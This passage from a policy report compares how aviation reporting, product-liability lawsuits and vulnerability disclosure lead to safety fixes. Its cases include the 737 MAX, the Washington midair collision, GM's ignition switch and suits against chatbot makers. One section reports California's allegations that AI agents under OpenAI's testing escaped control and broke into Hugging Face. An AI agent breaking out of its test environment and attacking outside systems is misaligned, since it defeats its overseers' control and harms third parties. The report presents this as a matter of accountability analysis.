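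*NASA ASRS Reports*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, notes that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver. The waiver brings in reports that NASA would otherwise never see, but it probably also skews the collection towards mistakes that pilots fear somebody has noticed. Pilots have less reason to report a badly placed instrument that has not yet caused a violation. The reports also lack a denominator, such as the total number of flights, so they can't be used alone to calculate how often a problem occurs.

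Wei and Heim's option of separate AI systems for learning and for accountability resembles this division between NASA and the FAA.

### Flight data, investigations and binding orders

Airline staff can also report through their employers under the Aviation Safety Action Program, and air traffic controllers have a similar programme. In flight-data programmes, airlines collect recordings from ordinary flights and look for patterns, such as repeated departures from the intended altitude. These programmes can detect problems that nobody has noticed or chosen to report. A national programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, combines reports and flight data from many airlines.

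The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and determines the probable cause. Its rules call an investigation a fact-finding proceeding with "no adverse parties", and federal law bars people who sue for damages from using its reports as evidence, as NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) explains. The board can therefore ask why a mistake was easy to make without having to decide who should pay for it.

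The NTSB cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but it can publish its judgement of each reply. It rates a reply "unacceptable" if the recipient disagrees, offers a substitute that would not solve the problem, or takes too long.

The FAA corrects unsafe aircraft mainly through airworthiness directives, which are legally binding rules that specify an unsafe condition, what owners must do about it and by when. Nobody may fly an aircraft that does not comply. In an emergency, the FAA can issue a directive without first asking for public comment. A directive may require a design change, such as a new part, or only an inspection or a change to the flight manual, a difference that mattered a great deal for the Boeing 737 MAX.

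### How much of the safety gain comes from reporting?

Flying has become far safer since 1974. In 1997, two US commissions called for cutting the accident rate by 80% within ten years, according to GAO, Congress's auditing office. Government and industry then worked together on the most common causes of fatal crashes, largely through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which studies accidents and safety data and develops measures that airlines adopt voluntarily. From 1998 to 2008, the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83%. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* describes voluntary reports as an important source of CAST's data.

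The FAA attributes the fall to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Ground-proximity warnings also improved over the same period, and airlines replaced old aircraft with more reliable ones. There was no comparison group of airlines without the reporting system, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall was due to it.

Risk was also falling worldwide, in countries with very different reporting arrangements. Flight Safety Foundation gives these estimates of a passenger's risk of death per flight boarded:

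| Period | Worldwide risk |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about half between the third period and the fourth, and by about two-thirds between the fourth and the fifth. The American fall of 83% was steeper, but that figure compares two points in time rather than ten-year averages, and much of the fall might have happened without CAST. Foreign airlines fly many of the same aircraft and benefit from the same repairs, so the worldwide trend does not show that American reporting had little effect.

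Death totals for a single country also depend heavily on a few crashes. The FAA told Congress in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) that one passenger had died on US airlines in ten years and more than 90 million flights. Both MAX crashes happened abroad, so neither affected that figure. In January 2025, a single collision over Washington killed 60 airline passengers.

Better evidence for reporting comes from cases in which a specific report led to a change. NHTSA (2016), in material on what road safety can learn from aviation, credits voluntary reports with improvements to training, operations and maintenance, most of which are changes to procedures. Reports can also contribute to the redesign of an aircraft, but the manufacturer and the regulator still have to agree that the fault is serious enough to justify it.

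### The 737 MAX: a warning in nine days, a repair in two years

The first 737 MAX crash led to a binding order within days, but the order did not change the aircraft. The MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. In both crashes, the sensor was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

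| Date | Event | Days since first crash |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight crashes off Indonesia, killing 189 people | 0 |
| 7 November 2018 | FAA issues an airworthiness directive | 9 |
| 3 December 2018 | FAA completes its risk estimate | 35 |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight crashes, killing 157 people | 132 |
| 13 March 2019 | FAA grounds the MAX | 135 |
| November 2020 | FAA allows the MAX to return to service | About 750 |

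The November directive cautioned pilots to review the procedure for an aircraft that pitches down by itself, but it did not mention MCAS, according to Aerospace America. A month later, FAA analysts estimated that the fault could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if left uncorrected. FlightGlobal reports that they assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that they also assumed 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds.

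The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, later told Congress that the agency had been taking "immediate aggressive action". In Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), the agency says it used the estimate to validate its directive. A rough calculation suggests why an estimate of 15 crashes might have seemed compatible with waiting for a repair. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. A fleet of 400, roughly the number in service by early 2019, would have a crash about every 24 years. The chance of a crash during a few months' wait for new software would be 1% to 2%.

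That reasoning depends on the assumption about the pilots. If ten crews in 100 failed to react in time, rather than one, the expected number of crashes would be ten times higher. A crew that did not know MCAS existed had to work out what was wrong amid cockpit alarms and alerts that one lawmaker described as "a cacophony". The aircraft's record was another reason to doubt the estimate. The MAX had carried passengers only since May 2017, according to the House Transportation Committee (2020), yet it had already crashed once, after far fewer than 9,600 aircraft-years. One crash is weak evidence about a rate, but a crash that early was very unlikely if the estimate was right, so it should have made the FAA less confident in the estimate.

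The agency therefore had a cause and an estimate of the danger more than three months before the second crash. A faster reporting system would have made little difference, because the mistake was relying on a warning to pilots until the repair was ready. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors instead of relying on one, and limited how often and how strongly it could push the nose down. The FAA required the new software before the aircraft could fly again. Grounding the fleet therefore prevented further harm for the 20 months until the MAX returned to service, and ensured that no airline could carry passengers in one without the repair.

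### Thousands of close encounters over Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a path along the Potomac River that the FAA had marked on its charts. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and its approach crossed the route. At the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter over the eastern shore would pass about 75 feet beneath a jet on the normal descent, and one farther from the shore would pass even closer. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

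Safety there depended on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the controller that he could see the jet. The NTSB concluded that the helicopter crew was unaware of the coming collision and that the jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact. The controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words.

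Near misses had been happening for years. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport handled 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings. The NTSB counted 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other, or about one for every 62 take-offs and landings. Most were probably routine where pilots relied on visual separation, but in 85 of them the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

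*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony by the NTSB's chair, Homendy (2026), gives the final investigation's full analysis of why extensive evidence led to so little action. Through the airline reporting programme alone, pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. FAA software designed to find risky events produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near collision, because they mostly checked whether someone had broken a rule. Visual separation allows aircraft to pass very close to each other legally, so a check for violations could miss the danger.

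Other organisations had only part of the evidence. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, studied its pilots' reports but could not see the FAA's radar-based measurements. The Army did not take part in the national data-sharing programme and had no programme for analysing flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know how often its pilots flew above the route's maximum altitude. Its safety manager had received no reports of near collisions around the airport. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had triggered collision warnings in airliners. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out, which suggests that telling operators about these warnings could have prevented some close calls.

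The airport's controllers had identified this specific danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled that managers gave no explanation for not adopting it. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused, saying the term applied to movements on the ground. These warnings look clearer in hindsight, and thousands of encounters without a collision could easily have seemed like proof that the arrangement worked.

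Between 2011 and 2023, controllers filed roughly 40 confidential reports a year about the airport, and they told investigators that they felt comfortable using the reporting system. But some other FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one safety specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. The system protected people who filed reports but did not oblige managers to act on the reports. Unusually, the FAA also ran the air traffic system that needed correcting. The NTSB could criticise the FAA but could not order it to move the route.

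The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* places most of the responsibility on organisations rather than on the two crews. Its probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. It also includes the FAA's failure to review the route and available data or act on earlier recommendations, and its overreliance on visual separation. The board also listed as causes the tower staff's high workload, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of possible altimeter errors, which led the crew to fly too high.

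### How quickly recommendations become changes

The NTSB asked for the most urgent change before it published its final report. On 11 March 2025 it recommended closing the dangerous section of Route 4 whenever aircraft were landing on runway 33 or taking off from it in the opposite direction. Three days later the FAA removed the section from its charts. This was 44 days after the collision and more than 11 years after the near collision in 2013. The FAA had already restricted helicopter flights near the airport before it removed the section.

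The final report followed in January 2026 with 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA (NTSB, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*, 2026). By September, the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable (Shepardson, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, 2026). The FAA had not necessarily finished the work on the other 22, because the board can rate a reply acceptable while work is still under way, as it did with the FAA's plan for a replacement helicopter route.

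The most important disagreement was about ADS-B In, equipment that receives position broadcasts from other aircraft and shows pilots the traffic around them. Aircraft in busy airspace generally have to broadcast their position, but they do not have to carry ADS-B In. In an NTSB simulation, a system using it alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and gave the helicopter's direction and distance. The system the crew actually had announced only "Traffic, traffic", about 20 seconds before impact. It could not follow this with an instruction to climb or descend, because its designers had blocked such instructions below 900 feet during landing to avoid false alarms.

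The helicopter pilots carried tablets that could have shown the jet and displayed an alert 48 seconds before the collision. But they were probably not looking at the tablets while flying low at night with night-vision goggles, and they could not have heard an alert over the noise of the helicopter. The NTSB therefore asked for a cockpit display with an alert that pilots can hear.

The NTSB had recommended similar equipment for air-tour aircraft after two of them collided over Alaska in 2019. In November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that it would not pursue additional requirements of this kind. An FAA official later told the NTSB's investigative hearing that the agency supported requiring ADS-B In wherever aircraft must broadcast their position. In July 2026 the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the agency could act without Congress but would prefer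 direction from lawmakers.

Removing a line from a chart costs far less than installing equipment in every aircraft that uses busy airspace, which helps explain why the first change took weeks and the second has taken years. Politics has added to the delay. The Senate unanimously passed a bill to require ADS-B In in December 2025, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House. The House passed a broader bill in April 2026. On 7 December 2026, leaders from both chambers announced a compromise that would cover civilian and military aircraft, with an exception for high-security missions, according to *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (Associated Press, 2026). Congress had not yet voted on it. The deadline for installing the equipment would be 2031, about six years after the collision, according to *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan aviation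 safety deal following deadly 2025 crash* (Blair, 2026).

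## What do lawsuits teach designers, and how late does the lesson come?

A medicines regulator decides which signals to pursue, and the FAA decides which aircraft to ground, but any injured person who can find a lawyer can start a tort suit. The court's job is then to decide whether the defendant must pay for the injury, not to improve the product, so any design change is a by-product that may come years later or not at all.

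The injured person can argue that the company was negligent, that is, failed to take reasonable care. Product liability law adds claims about the product itself. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, describe three kinds of defect. If one heater leaves the factory with loose wiring, it has a manufacturing defect. If every heater of that model tips over easily and a wider base would have prevented this, the design is defective. If the heater is safe only at a distance from curtains and the maker leaves this out of the manual, it has failed to warn. A company can answer a claim about warnings by changing the label, but a design claim pressures it to change the product.

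Lawsuits can affect designs in several ways. A company may make a product safer to avoid paying damages. Its insurer, which pays many such claims, may charge more or refuse cover unless the company takes a precaution. Discovery, the stage before trial when each side has to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, can reveal a fault the company hid or never understood.

### How much safety does the threat of damages buy?

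In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that a precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a $2 million repair would prevent ten injuries that each cause $1 million of harm. The expected loss is $10 million, so a company that does not make the repair is negligent. But the company's own expected bill also depends on the share of victims who sue and win, s, the number of years before it pays, t, and the annual return it can earn on the money meanwhile, r:

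expected bill = P × L × s ÷ (1 + r)^t

With a return of 8% a year, the bill in today's money is:

| Victims who win damages | Paid at once | Paid after six years |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | $10 million | $6.3 million |
| One in ten | $1 million | $630,000 |

If only one victim in ten wins damages, a company that cares about nothing but the damages it pays will save money by leaving the fault unfixed. In this example, the low chance of having to pay weakens the incentive to fix the fault much more than the delay does. The delay also means that more people get hurt while the case continues.

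In some fields, a tenth of victims or fewer sue. Schwartz (2015), in *Introspection Through Litigation*, cites one estimate that 10% of medical malpractice victims sued, and another that under 2% of medical negligence cases led to a claim. Lawsuits followed 44% of vehicle injuries but only 7% of injuries at work. Courts can make up for missing claims by awarding punitive damages on top of the victim's loss. If one victim in ten recovers damages, an award of ten times the loss would restore the full incentive to prevent harm, but a court rarely knows how many victims never sued.

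### The dispute over whether liability makes products safer

Companies also lose customers when their products hurt people, and regulators may already require the precaution. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that for many widely sold products these pressures leave little for lawsuits to add. They point to studies of three industries:

- Makers of small private aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The fatal accident rate kept falling, but no faster than before.
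- Lawsuits over a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year in the late 1970s to 217 a year in the mid-1980s. The vaccine stayed essentially the same.
- A study of American cars from 1950 to 1988 found no measurable effect of liability on deaths.

Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. Polinsky and Shavell report that for every dollar a victim receives, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. They think the case for liability is stronger when a product sells in small numbers, or when it injures people who never bought it and so can't punish the maker by shopping elsewhere.

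Goldberg and Zipursky reply that weak evidence of a benefit doesn't show there is none, and that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. Aircraft makers have strong reasons to prevent crashes even without lawsuits, and biology limits how far anyone can redesign a vaccine. They also argue that the three pressures are not independent, since a lawsuit can uncover facts that alarm customers and regulators. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this effect but give it less weight. Goldberg and Zipursky also object that someone wrongfully injured by a product should be able to hold its maker to account, whatever effect lawsuits have on accident rates.

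Both sides cite John Graham's case studies of car safety. He found that liability was never necessary for a safety improvement, because other pressures would eventually have produced it, but that liability sometimes seemed to bring the improvement sooner. Polinsky and Shavell emphasise the first finding, and Goldberg and Zipursky the second. Earlier improvement matters a great deal for a widely used product, but neither side has a good estimate of how much time liability saves, and case studies are a weak basis for one.

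### What organisations learn from being sued

Managers can learn things about their own organisation from a lawsuit. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), the legal scholar Joanna Schwartz interviewed 35 people responsible for risk and patient safety in American hospitals and surveyed risk managers, 413 of whom replied. Most said that information from lawsuits had helped them find and correct errors. Lawsuits were especially good at revealing missed diagnoses, which may not become apparent until long after the patient has gone home. After one hospital noticed a cluster of claims about blood clots in the lungs and changed its procedures, its risk manager reported far fewer injuries and claims.

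This evidence comes from people describing their own work, and fewer than one in twelve of those who received the survey replied. Hospitals that pay attention to lawsuits were probably more likely to answer. But Schwartz found that hospitals had become more open about errors even though patients could still sue, which is evidence against the common belief that malpractice suits only teach doctors to hide mistakes. People gave legal protection for hospitals' internal discussions as one reason for this openness, so her findings do not show that staff would speak as freely without it.

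Few police departments learn from lawsuits in this way. Schwartz attributes the difference to whether an organisation has an incentive to improve, believes that claims contain useful information, and employs somebody to read them. One department that read its claims found a cluster about head injuries involving officers on the night shift at a single station. After retraining and closer supervision, the blows to the head and the lawsuits declined.

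Lawsuits can also add to a skilled official investigation. After a small Cessna crashed in December 2004, the NTSB could not determine the cause. Experts working on a lawsuit later found a hole in an oil line, and the NTSB adopted their explanation, according to Schwartz, who relies here on an account by the law firm involved.

### The ignition switch that changed without a new number

General Motors (GM) corrected a dangerous ignition switch in new cars in 2006, but did not recall the older cars until 2014. The original switch, used in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars, turned too easily. If it slipped out of position while the car was moving, the engine stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate.

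GM later hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. He told the US Senate that engineers knew about the stalls from the start but did not consider them a safety problem (Valukas, 2014, *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*). Those who investigated in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that the airbags would fail too, so they debated whether a repair was worth its cost. They had badly underestimated the loss, and Hand's test gives the wrong answer when the people applying it do not understand the harm.

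The engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version in April 2006, and it went into production that summer, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. He did not change the part number, so when GM's investigators saw that later cars had far fewer airbag failures, their records still showed the same switch in every car. When an investigator asked him in 2009 whether the switch had changed, he said no. He later said he did not remember authorising the change, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

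In 2011, GM's outside lawyers warned that the company might have to pay punitive damages for leaving the problem unresolved for so long. Valukas found that even this warning created no urgency. The same year, the parents of Brooke Melton, who had died in a crash in her 2005 Cobalt, sued GM. Their expert took her switch apart and compared it with a new one from a dealer. The two had the same part number but different components inside. Schwartz notes that neither GM nor the federal road safety regulator had taken this simple step.

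GM's investigators learned of the expert's finding in 2013, and the company took another ten months to begin the recall, which eventually covered about 2.6 million cars. GM later admitted failing to disclose the defect from spring 2012 to about February 2014, and agreed to forfeit $900 million. By then it had acknowledged 15 deaths, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015). But IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports 124 confirmed deaths.

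The better switch already existed before the lawsuit, which helped get it to the owners of older cars more than seven years after new cars had it. The threat of damages had little visible effect, even when GM's own lawyers explained it, but the expert's examination gave investigators the fact they were missing. They might have found it without a lawsuit. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, argued that reports of deaths and injuries that GM handled under a federal early-warning scheme had pointed to the switch as early as 2004.

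### Pooling old claims to find causes

A malpractice case is usually about what one doctor did, so a problem that many doctors share is easy to overlook. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to collect closed claims, meaning claims that had ended in a payment, a judgment or no payment. Anaesthetists read insurers' files and recorded on a standard form what had gone wrong, how badly the patient was hurt and whether better monitoring could have prevented the injury.

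In 1988 the researchers described 14 healthy patients whose hearts had stopped unexpectedly during spinal anaesthesia. Together the cases suggested that doctors needed to watch for warning signs and treat them faster, though an anaesthetist who saw only one case might have put it down to bad luck. By 1990 the project had 1,541 claims. About a third involved breathing problems, and most of those patients had died or suffered brain damage. Some patients had received too little air, and in others the breathing tube had gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe.

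Two devices can reveal such problems within minutes. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows whether the tube is in the right place. The society adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986 and required pulse oximetry from 1990. Some malpractice insurers offered discounts to anaesthetists who used the new monitors.

The first standards came before most of the project's results, which weakens the case that the project made anaesthesia safer. In 2006 its researchers reported that the share of claims involving death or brain damage had fallen between 1975 and 2000, but that the fall did not seem to be linked to the spread of the monitors. The claims data also do not include the total number of patients who had anaesthesia, so they cannot show how often it injures people. They are better for learning how injuries happen,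 but a claim often takes years to close, so even that information may describe equipment and methods that doctors no longer use.

### Chatbot suits and the changes that followed

In October 2024 Megan Garcia brought one of the best-known suits over an AI chatbot. She sued Character Technologies, whose service lets people talk with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she argued that the company had designed a dangerous product and failed to warn about it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families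 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 made similar claims about ChatGPT in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco that August. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that the teenager had used the product in ways its terms prohibited.

Both companies changed their products soon after the suits. Character Technologies announced new protections for minors on the day Garcia's suit became public. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls about a month later.

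These dates do not prove that the suits caused the changes. A feature that appears on the day of a suit, or a month later, was probably already in development. The companies were also facing critical press coverage, a federal inquiry into chatbots and children that began in September 2025, and a California law on companion chatbots signed that October. The suits may have added to those pressures, as Goldberg and Zipursky would expect, which makes the suits' separate effect even harder to measure. Internal records of when the work began, who asked for it and why would be much better evidence.

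*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five private complaints and eight by state attorneys general from one week in October 2026. One couple alleges that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter, who had epilepsy, to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If courts accept such defences, developers will have less reason to fear damages, although the suits may still reveal evidence.

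### What sealed settlements hide

Settlements often require both sides to keep the terms secret, and judges can order lawyers to keep documents from discovery confidential. Endo (2026) explains in *Judicial Miseducation From Litigation Secrecy* that a company worried about other claims may pay extra for secrecy. That can be a good deal for the injured family, but the next victim's lawyers may have to repeat the same investigation, and competitors with similar designs do not learn from the evidence. Endo also notes that secrecy may help courts by sparing them some side disputes.

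The Melton family settled confidentially with GM in September 2013, about five months before the recall began. GM knew by then what the expert had found, but most owners of the affected cars did not. In the Garcia case, the settlement made the public less likely to see records showing why Character Technologies changed its service.

The anaesthetists' project offers a partial solution, because insurers let researchers study confidential files and publish the patterns without naming patients or doctors. This would be harder with AI models. There are thousands of anaesthetists, but so few leading AI developers that describing a fault might be enough to identify the company.

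### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing of AI agents, which had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The suit is a public enforcement action, brought on behalf of the state's people under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, rather than an injured person's claim for compensation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to end the alleged violations and remove the danger, along with civil penalties, repayment of money improperly obtained and any profits from the violations.

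The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, too little to influence a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count many more, for example by treating each misleading statement to a customer as a violation. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than the penalty, because OpenAI could pay the penalty without changing its testing.

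The state can also demand information before it sues, and it served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

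The suit came about four months after the break-in, which is fast for litigation. But OpenAI had said in August that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring, so the suit did not prompt those plans. The suit might still lead a court to check whether OpenAI has carried them out.

### The EU makes software a product

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to sue over software. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. Damage includes medically recognised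 harm to mental health, which matters for claims about chatbots.

Lawyers in many European countries cannot demand documents as widely as American lawyers can. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court will presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows the defect or link is likely.

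The directive also makes companies responsible for some faults that appear after release. Normally a maker can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. A developer that could repair a model but doesn't would therefore risk liability.

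Claimants generally have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A company can still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product, though member states may restrict that defence. The first judgments under the new rules are probably years away, but insurers and developers can respond to the risk before then.

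## How does vulnerability disclosure get software repaired?

A tort suit starts with an injury, but a security researcher can often report a software flaw before anyone has used it to do harm. She cannot order the vendor (the company that makes the software) to repair the flaw and rarely has grounds to sue, but she can make the flaw public. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a set of customs for using that power to get flaws repaired without helping attackers in the meantime.

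### From a private report to an installed update

On 1 September 2025, Google's Project Zero told Samsung about a flaw in the software its phones use to decode images. Samsung had a fix on 7 October. The first phone known to have received it, a Galaxy S24 Ultra, got it on 28 October, according to Project Zero's list of its 2025 reports. A typical case goes through six steps.

1. The finder reports the flaw privately, with a technical description. She can also ask for help from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University.
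2. The vendor confirms the flaw. Its engineers reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is.
3. A deadline runs. Project Zero extends its 90 days by up to 14 if the vendor commits to a fix within that time, but allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets 45 days, whether or not a patch exists, though the centre negotiates with vendors and may publish earlier or later in special cases.
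4. The vendor releases a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw.
5. The vendor or coordinator publishes an advisory, which tells users what to update, and a record in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. The catalogue gives each flaw a number, so that vendors, users and makers of scanning tools can be sure they mean the same one. The US standards agency NIST then adds an entry to its National Vulnerability Database.
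6. Users install the patch. Project Zero keeps the technical details private during the 30 days it allows for this.

Since July 2025, within about a week of each report, Project Zero has also announced which product is affected and when the deadline expires, as Willis explains. The announcement doesn't describe the flaw, but companies that build on the affected component then know to expect a fix.

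### Why the deadline gives the finder leverage

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to publish, on the theory that any announcement before a patch would expose users to attack. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took over six months and that some flaws were never fixed. Customers did not know about the flaws, so they could not complain about the wait.

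A deadline makes delay more damaging for the vendor. If there is no patch on day 90, customers learn that their software has a flaw and that the vendor has known about it for three months. The finder does not have to persuade a regulator or prove an injury. But vendors have to believe that the finder will publish, so Project Zero seldom makes exceptions. It had extended its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. A vendor can't avoid publication by denying the problem either, because Project Zero publishes the details immediately if the vendor refuses to fix a flaw. It reasons that a bug with no security consequences doesn't need to be kept secret.

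Publishing an unrepaired flaw may also endanger users. Project Zero argues that the added danger is small, because a serious attack usually needs several flaws, and anyone skilled enough to build such an attack could probably find another flaw to use instead. It also points out that attackers regularly find the same flaws as researchers, so keeping a flaw secret does not necessarily keep users safe.

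A study of 473 exploited flaws by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute is less reassuring. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, attack code released before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies treat the repair as more urgent. The sample left out flaws that attackers never used, so it could not show how often the threat of publication had produced a patch in time. The result also concerns working attack code, which a finder can withhold even when she publishes the flaw on schedule.

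### How quickly vendors repair flaws

The best-known statistical evidence that publishing a flaw speeds up its repair is *An empirical analysis of software vendors' patch release behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues. They found that once a flaw was public, the chance that its vendor would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Flaws did not become public at random, so differences between the flaws may explain part of the increase.

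Project Zero's own record is consistent with this. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 reported flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the 14-day extension. The remaining 60 became public without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

Vendors took an average of 67 days to repair flaws in 2019, 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021, according to Schoen (2022), a member of Google Project Zero. By 3 November 2026, vendors had fixed 57 of the flaws on the team's list for that year, taking 48 days on average, with a median of 42. Those figures leave out the slowest cases because they count only fixed flaws. Another 44 flaws were still within their deadlines and six were overdue. Five of the six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the oldest reports dated from 17 March.

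Schoen warns that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports unusually well, because they trust the team and know it will publish. Project Zero has also acknowledged that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that have no deadline. To that extent, a deadline only changes the order in which vendors fix flaws.

For web browsers, Schoen could also see how long each stage of a repair took, because browser developers work on the code in public. The table gives these times in average days for 75 flaws reported from 2019 to 2021. WebKit is the engine of Apple's Safari.

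| Browser | Report to public fix | Public fix to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Firefox | 17 | 21 | 38 |
| WebKit | 12 | 61 | 73 |

Engineers usually wrote the fix within three weeks, but getting it to users took longer than writing it. That delay is dangerous because an attacker can read the fix in the public code and work out which flaw it removes. Firefox's developers hold security fixes back from the public code so that attackers have less time to do this before users receive the fix.

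### Patches also inform attackers

Attackers also study patches, and in Project Zero's experience they quickly work out the details of the flaw even if the vendor and the finder say nothing. A patch therefore protects the people who install it but can increase the danger for everyone else. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. About two months later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers that still lacked the patch.

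It is often hard to find out how many people remain exposed. Project Zero's list records when the first known user's device received each fix, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 flaws fixed in 2026. Even a known date covers only one device. The first phone received the fix for the Samsung flaw eight weeks after the report, so reaching the rest took longer. Automatic updates help because they do not depend on users noticing an advisory.

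### Removing a whole class of flaws

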